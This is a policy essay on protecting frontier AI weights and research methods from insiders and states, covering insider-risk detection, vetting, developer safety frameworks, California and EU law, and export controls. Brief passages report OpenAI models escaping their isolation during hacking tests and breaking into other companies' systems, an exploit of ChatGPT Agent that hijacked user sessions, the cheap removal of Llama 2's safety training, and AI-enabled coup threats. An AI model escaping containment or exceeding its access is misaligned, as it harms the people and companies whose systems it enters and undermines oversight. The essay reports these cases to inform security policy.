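RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and about the importance of personnel security and compartmentalising information. They disagreed about physical defences such as soundproofing and radio shielding. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Measures that would slow research were the most controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's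 secrets justified the disruption, which security experts are not well placed to judge.

### Insider-risk programmes

An insider-risk programme tries to identify employees who might take secrets, limit what they can take, and deal with problems before they become thefts. Developers are hiring for this work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recruited 33 people for counterintelligence roles by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu describes an OpenAI advertisement for an investigator with at least eight years' experience and an American security clearance, at a base salary of up to $500,000. The job involves piecing together evidence from system logs, access records and interviews, and inspecting suppliers as well as staff.

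The head of Strider said in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider sells intelligence about such threats, so it benefits when companies believe this.

RAND introduces screening of new staff at ISL3. A background check can find a false CV, a criminal record or an undisclosed employer, but it can't show what someone will decide to do later. Huxiu reports advice to also examine social contacts and finances, or even use lie detectors. Repeating a modest check every few years seems more useful than making the first one more intrusive, since people's circumstances change.

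Security teams monitor for leaks with separate tools that gather logs from across the company, detect sensitive files leaving it, and flag unusual behaviour. At ISL4, RAND adds "canary traps", in which each group gets a slightly different version of a document. If one version appears elsewhere, the developer knows which group's copy leaked. RAND suggests altering details such as training settings, but an honest researcher who relied on a false setting could waste an expensive experiment.

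When someone leaves the company, the developer should cut off all their accounts, recover their devices and check whether company files remain in their personal storage. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have found that many insiders who steal intellectual property take some of it within about a month of resigning, so investigators should review the person's recent file transfers. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files about 19 months before he left, which is a reason to look further back.

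No exit procedure removes what a researcher remembers. Courts in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally will not enforce an agreement not to join a competitor. Where such agreements are lawful, a developer could pay a departing researcher to wait a year, by which time many of their insights might be out of date, but this would keep a capable person idle.

**Travel rules.** At ISL4 the developer must approve international travel in advance, and at ISL5 it may forbid some trips. This caution is justified because MSS officers have copied visitors' computers in hotel rooms. Lending travellers an empty laptop removes much of that risk and still lets them go. A ban also protects what the traveller knows, but it is hardest on employees whose parents live in the forbidden country.

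Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers, who studied insider cases, argued in 2015 that trouble often develops when a vulnerable person is under stress and their employer ignores the warning signs or handles them badly. Counselling, help with debts and a fair hearing for grievances could interrupt that process. Dejan Karabasevic, for example, was unhappy at AMSC before Sinovel recruited him.

Support can also weaken blackmail. RAND describes how a recruiter persuades someone to break a minor rule, then threatens to report it unless the person does more. The threat is much weaker if employees know they can admit a small breach and keep their jobs. Knowing they can speak up without losing their jobs also matters to employees whose relatives abroad have had a visit from the police. Espionage is too rare for anyone to have measured how many thefts such support prevents, but the support is cheap and also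 helps honest staff.

### What catches insiders, and whom it accuses

Google's system for detecting unusual access, Facade, is among the few that a large company has described in detail. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that represents an employee by role, team and meetings, and a document by the people who have opened it before. The model rates an event as more suspicious the further apart these two representations are. Google had too few real thefts to learn from, so it trained the model on ordinary activity and on artificial mismatches between people and documents.

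The system also ignores an unusual event if several people with similar jobs did much the same thing, and groups the remaining events by employee. In simulated attacks, it wrongly flagged fewer than one employee in 10,000 per day. For single events, the false-alarm rate was as low as 0.0003 per cent. At ten million events a day, that still means 30 false alarms, three times Google's limit of ten investigations a day. A rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

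Such small error rates matter because thieves are rare. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, two of whom steal secrets during the year, and its software catches both. With one false alarm per 10,000 employees a day, it produces 0.4 false alarms a day, or 100 in 250 working days. The share of alarms that point to a thief is

2 ÷ (2 + 100) ≈ 2 per cent.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the software would flag innocent people 40 times a day, or 10,000 times a year. Only about one alarm in 5,000 would be genuine.

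An alarm is therefore a reason to check the records, but very weak grounds for accusing anyone. A second, independent check helps a great deal. If a review of file transfers clears 95 of the 100 innocent employees and still flags a thief nine times out of ten, about a quarter of those left on the list will be thieves (1.8 ÷ 6.8).

Lie detectors do much worse. In a 2003 review, the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people.

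Google evaluated Facade, its system for detecting insider threats, using its own staff and simulated attacks, so real thieves may be harder to catch. Kantchelian and colleagues assume that a rogue employee behaves differently from others in the same role. Google had used Facade since 2018, but such a system would probably not have flagged Ding for opening documents within the scope of his job.

People often notice what software misses. In its 2024 survey of fraud by employees, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43 per cent of cases, more than any other method. Espionage differs from fraud, but a tip also led Google to Ding's main uploads. A trusted way to report concerns may therefore be as useful as better monitoring, but staff will not use it if they expect the company to ruin an innocent colleague.

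### Vetting by nationality

At ISL5, RAND would restrict certain insights to cleared staff from a single country, such as the United States. One objection is that American AI research depends heavily on people from other countries. About 35 per cent of researchers at American institutions with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, took their first degree in China, roughly as many as took it in the United States. Some of them have since become Americans, and the conference may not represent secretive frontier developers well. But when Meta named 11 researchers for its new superintelligence laboratory in 2025, all were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The New York Times.

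Most leading researchers of Chinese origin who work in the United States stay there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, followed 100 who were working in the country in 2019 and found 87 still there. It also saw signs, in limited data, that more talented researchers now never leave China. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the study, says in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) that the American industry is "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent". Excluding researchers of Chinese origin could push some of them to work for Chinese developers, as fear of the China Initiative may have done to other scientists.

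The one serious argument for a nationality rule is that the Chinese government can put pressure on an employee's relatives in China, and an honest employee may give in. But the base-rate problem applies here too. Even if one Chinese-born researcher in 1,000 would steal for a state, compared with one in 10,000 other researchers, excluding everyone born in China would remove 999 honest people for each thief.

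Citizenship is a poor guide to loyalty. Dongfan Chung was an American citizen with a security clearance, and Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's code, had worked for an allied intelligence agency. American law also generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American developers can protect national security and keep recruiting the best researchers if they vet people according to risk. A developer could judge that risk by a person's access and conduct. Everyone who knows the most valuable methods, including executives, would face the same deeper checks, and everyone would have to disclose outside jobs, foreign payments and attempts at pressure. Ding's secret role as head of a Chinese startup would have broken the disclosure rule whatever his nationality.

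Checks on conduct may still fail to identify a person who has done nothing wrong yet until it is too late. A government might reasonably insist on its own clearances for a compartment of 20 people with an exceptionally dangerous secret, because the developer would lose the help of relatively few colleagues. That reasoning does not justify requiring government clearances across a whole company.

### What secrecy costs

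The best evidence on how secrecy affects the speed of research comes from outside AI. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders appear to have kept the inventions out of public view, but they also reduced and delayed later work that built on those inventions. Secrecy inside a single AI company may slow research less, because colleagues can still share some work, or it may slow research more if the company depends on quick exchanges between teams.

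The wartime atomic bomb project illustrates both the benefits and the risks of openness inside an organisation. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos solved three calculation problems in nine months without knowing what they were for, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them. This is one man's recollection, and the group also improved its methods, but motivation and understanding probably both helped. Scientists at Los Alamos also shared their work more freely than those elsewhere in the project, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed what he learned to the Soviet Union.

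Secrecy also endangered the Manhattan Project's workers. Staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know enough about the bomb to realise that storing too much material together could start a nuclear reaction. A visiting physicist noticed the danger, and Feynman then had to persuade the army to let him explain it to the staff.

Compartmentalising research could also hinder AI safety work, though nobody appears to have measured this. A team testing a model for dangerous behaviour may need to know how others trained it, and outside researchers cannot check a method they have never seen. Confidentiality agreements can also discourage warnings. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit terms to take vested shares from departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

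A developer can reduce the harm that secrecy does to safety work by giving safety staff access across compartments, though this makes each of them a more valuable target for recruiters. It can also publish its tests and the failures they reveal while keeping its training recipes secret. But safety methods and training recipes can't always be separated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both better behaved and much more useful, so a developer that shares its best safety methods may be helping competitors build better products.

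## What developers and governments have done, and how far they should go

Developers have so far mostly decided for themselves how much security to pay for. The largest publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they take when a model has any of them. These frameworks deal mainly with terrorists and criminals, and commit developers to little protection against determined states.

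### What the developers promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The Google DeepMind details come from a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

| Developer | Security standard | What triggers it | Attackers it leaves out | Outside checks |
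|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "ASL-3", a package of security measures and filters against misuse | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | States that target the company, sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state | A yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, and reviews of some risk reports |
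| OpenAI | Encryption, approval by several people, monitoring and staff screening | Any frontier model that Californian or EU law covers | None named, and it doesn't name the attackers it aims to stop | Standard security audits and certification |
| Google DeepMind | "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | A model reaches a threshold for dangerous misuse | States | Few |

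xAI set a similar standard in its framework of August 2025, which promised security good enough to stop a motivated attacker that is not a state. It said it would review its own compliance and let employees report breaches anonymously. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 developers, covers companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. One Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.AI), did sign an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this matters to them mainly before release.

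In October 2024 Anthropic described the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Employees would no longer have permanent access to the weights. They would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval each time they accessed them. The company also planned to sweep its offices for listening devices and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing the filters than by theft. That argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers,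 but it doesn't address the threat from a state, which needs only one copy and one employee willing to take it. The standard probably wouldn't cover an insider like Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's code.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, the RAND level meant to stop ordinary state operations. This recommendation applies when a model can replace the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, or when models can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic itself promises to maintain ASL-3 or better and to research extreme security. An earlier version of the policy went further and required protection against state-level thieves for any model that could dramatically accelerate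 AI research.

Anthropic argues that a developer that stops to add protections may be overtaken by less careful competitors. This is a better argument against pausing than against security, because a developer that skips security to stay ahead can still lose its lead to whoever steals its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic now promises to make good arguments for its decisions and then decides for itself whether they are good.

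Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. The yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether those procedures kept intruders out.

Anthropic's timetable is also tight. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it considers it plausible that its models could automate top research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, without the matching physical security, to measure how much such networks would slow its staff. It also planned to run some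 models in isolated environments soon.

**Google DeepMind.** The 2+ standard dates from April 2026. In a September 2025 version, Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Like Anthropic, it thus ties protection against states more to automated research than to weapons.

OpenAI's framework includes two outside checks. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked as described over several months. ISO 27001 certification covers whether a company manages security risks systematically. Both can expose ordinary carelessness, but neither shows the public whether a foreign intelligence service could get the weights.

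OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties extra safeguards to a model's abilities. A model at the "High" level must have them before release, and a model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified what "Critical" would require.

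That gap became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra would clearly be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI had already tightened its security after an accident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during internal hacking tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The new controls described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) include stronger isolation from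 the internet, fewer standing privileges for staff and continuous simulated attacks. OpenAI designed these controls to contain its own models, but most would also hinder a human intruder.

### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main security duty applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

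The law sets no minimum standard of protection. A developer that promised only to keep out amateurs, and did so, would comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would make any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026). This would be a clear improvement, because governments need to know about a theft to respond to it.

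EU law requires more. Under the AI Act, general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must have an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and a model is presumed to pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore come under the European rule but not the Californian one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million.

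Developers can show they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. A March 2025 draft called for at least SL3. The final code lets the developer choose the level and refers to states only implicitly, as "other expected threat actors". The code is stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. If somebody exfiltrates a model's weights in a serious security breach, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office within five days.

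OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The headings in OpenAI's list of protections closely follow those in the code, so the code seems to have influenced at least how the company describes its security. OpenAI's public framework is a summary, and the company may have named the attackers it plans for in the version it gives regulators.

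The code sensibly exempts a model from its security measures if some open-weight model is more capable.

### Export controls, American and Chinese

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of model weights for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for 18 close allies. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Critics had objected mainly to the rule's limits on chip sales, so the control on weights was dropped without much separate debate.

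The rule could have made thefts easier to prosecute, though it would not have prevented them, since thieves would ignore the licence requirement. Wilfully exporting a controlled item without a licence carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant meant to benefit a foreign government, an intent they failed to prove against Linwei Ding.

The government has since used export controls for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Controlling who may use a model does not by itself make the company guard the weights better.

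China protects its AI technology too. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. The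 ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

Like the abandoned American rule, the draft regulates the model itself but not its answers, so it would not stop a foreign company from distilling a Chinese model. The draft also suggests that Chinese officials think their developers have secrets worth keeping, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those developers depend mainly on copying.

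### What the US government offers developers

So far the American government has mostly offered help. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told defence, intelligence and homeland-security agencies to work with developers against hackers and insiders. It also called for a centre where companies could share warnings about threats to AI, and for new security standards for sensitive AI data centres. The White House memorandum of April 2026 added intelligence-sharing about distillation.

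Testing is the most concrete form of government help. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that experts at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The experts could combine these flaws with another trick to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The test covered a product rather than the storage of model weights, but it shows that government specialists can find problems a leading developer has missed.

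Congress has also begun to use the government's buying power to improve AI security. The defence act of December 2025 directed the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI companies that supply it. The framework must address insider threats, tampering and theft. The Pentagon can eventually make it a condition of contracts, though developers that don't want Pentagon business could ignore it.

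### What makes security rules work

In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a working system needs a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and penalties for failure. When one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps. Companies would regard the rules as legitimate only if the rules were proportionate to each company's risks and means and regulators consulted the industry.

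The histories of these industries show why each part matters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attack that a power plant must be able to defeat, and it stages a mock assault on each plant at least once every three years to test whether it can. The government's counter-terrorism programme for chemical plants lost its authority in July 2023, when Congress let the law behind it expire. Officials could no longer require inspections of high-risk sites or check whether people with access were on the terrorist watch list. In health care, the government has detailed rules for protecting patients' data, but its inspector general reported in November 2024 that government audits had checked only eight of 180 requirements.

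SB 53 has an enforcement authority and penalties, but no minimum requirement or regular inspections. It relies partly on protections for whistleblowers, who can report only what they see. The EU can request information and evaluate models itself, and its fines are large enough to matter. But the AI Office has to judge what "adequate" means, and it has been able to fine developers for only a few months. Neither system includes anything like the mock assaults on nuclear plants.

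Mitch and colleagues set out four possible approaches for the United States.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that a government body enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Approval required to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification that the industry runs itself | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
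| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments. The United States currently combines the last approach with the beginnings of the second. Under the legally enforced approach, inspectors would visit high-risk developers, government hackers would test their defences, and the standards would include protection against foreign states. OpenAI also wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, so companies may resist less than the politics of regulation would suggest. But a company that favours rules in general may still object to a rule that closes its network.

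Only a government-enforced standard seems able to make every developer pay for defences against states. A developer bears the whole cost of those defences, but if a foreign army gets a model that can break into power grids, much of the damage falls on other people. An industry body would struggle to make its own members pay.

### The case for protection against states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who had warned its board about foreign theft, made the best-known case for such protection in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves and compress years of progress into months, and that whoever led at that point could gain a decisive military advantage. A country two years ahead could also slow down for six months to fix a dangerous problem and still be ahead, which would be impossible with a lead of two months. Theft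 would erase the lead and, with it, the time to work on safety. He thought that research methods needed protection even more urgently than weights, and that private companies could not protect either from China without the government.

Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. That period ended in June 2026, and there is no public evidence of such a leak. But the theft of a short insight could easily have stayed hidden, and developers have improved their security since he wrote. His expectation about automated research looks less speculative now that Anthropic considers it plausible for 2027.

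*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, compares the weights of the most capable models to the material for nuclear weapons. They worry most about terrorists and other rogue actors. They also oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because a rival that expected to be permanently dominated would probably sabotage the project first. They think this threat of sabotage could keep all sides cautious. Their plan depends on states being able to see roughly what their rivals are doing, so it requires strong security but not complete secrecy.

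Both works also argue that theft can undo a developer's safety measures. There is good evidence for this. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The modified model refused about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. Someone with stolen weights could do the same, and would also escape the developer's filters and account bans.

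### Objections and replies

**Open-weight models are close behind.** Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model without stealing anything. If the best open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, perfect security for closed weights delays the danger by about six months. Secrets about methods can also be short-lived. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method, apparently without copying OpenAI's.

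This objection is strong for ordinary commercial models but weaker for models that a developer keeps to itself, since these may be well ahead of anything on sale. Six months is also enough time to repair a lot of software. If a new model can find flaws in the systems that run hospitals and power grids, defenders can use it first only if attackers don't already have it. The lag may also grow if automated research speeds up the leading companies more than the rest.

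Secrecy concentrates power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people with exclusive control of very capable AI could seize a state. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who might refuse, but obedient AI systems could replace them. A secret national project would make such a plot easier to hide. A company would also face less scrutiny if only 50 people knew what its best model could do.

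But poor security has a similar danger, because an intruder or a corrupt executive could secretly alter a model so that it serves him. Davidson and his colleagues themselves recommend strong security for that reason, along with wider knowledge of what models can do. Protecting weights need not concentrate much power, because a developer can tell legislators, outside testers and the public about a model's abilities without giving them the weights. Keeping research methods secret is harder to reconcile with scrutiny, since safety testers may need to know them.

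Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race for superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because if winning gave one country lasting dominance, its rivals would have strong reason to escalate before it got there. Locking down the laboratories could speed up such a race if Beijing took it as a sign that one had begun. This concern has some historical support. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force partly in response. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a few.

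*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, suggests the opposite. It uses a mathematical model of teams that can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger can rise as the teams learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to take more risks. The model leaves out treaties, sabotage and copying a rival's work, so it is weak evidence about China and the United States. But it shows that openness between rivals does not always reduce the danger. Theft can also keep two countries nearly level, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners.

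The effect of secrecy on a race probably depends on what is secret. The missile gap grew from ignorance about how many weapons the other side had, not about how to build them. Two governments could tell each other how much computing power they use, let inspectors check, and still guard their model weights.

**Security slows research.** The best recent evidence is OpenAI's report that its changes in the summer of 2026 brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned run of that type was still on hold while it also gathered evidence about the model's behaviour. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. These measures serve safety as well as security, and none of them amounts to SL5.

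Whether such delays are worthwhile depends partly on how much theft they prevent. Suppose a thief would otherwise obtain *t* months of the leader's progress each year, and that security stops all of this but slows the leader's own work by a fraction *s*. Compared with no extra security, the leader's advantage after a year changes by

t − 12s months.

If *t* is three months, security that slows research by 10 per cent adds 1.8 months to the lead. At a 25 per cent slowdown the gain disappears, and beyond that the leader would do better to accept the theft. A two-week pause would lose only about 4 per cent of a year's research, even if it stopped all progress. SL5 could easily slow research by more than 25 per cent if it kept researchers in isolated buildings, but nobody has published a measurement. Anthropic's prototypes are useful because they could provide one, and the company should publish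 the results.

The formula accounts only for the lead. A government might accept a smaller lead to keep terrorists from getting a model that can design weapons, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome the delay.

### How far to go

The arguments support different levels of protection for different models. SL3 seems enough for a commercial model that is slightly better than the free alternatives. It would stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, and a state that got through would gain relatively little. By one account, OpenAI and Anthropic have not fully reached even that level, so reaching it is the most urgent goal.

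SL4 is justified for models that can attack well-defended networks on their own or do most of the work of AI research, and Astra appears to meet the first condition. For such models, the law should require a minimum security standard, prompt reports of any theft, and realistic attacks by government testers. The government should also offer to help vet the few people with the most access. The law could reasonably exempt smaller companies and any model whose capabilities an open-weight model already matches.

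The case for SL5 is weaker today because its costs are unknown and it might require closing off much of a company's research. The case would become much stronger if a model could speed up AI progress several times over, since a thief could use a stolen copy to catch up with its makers and perhaps overtake them. But secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, and a developer might get only a few months' warning before such a model was ready. Companies and governments should therefore pay for sites, hardware and trials now, and decide later whether to move their research into the secure sites.
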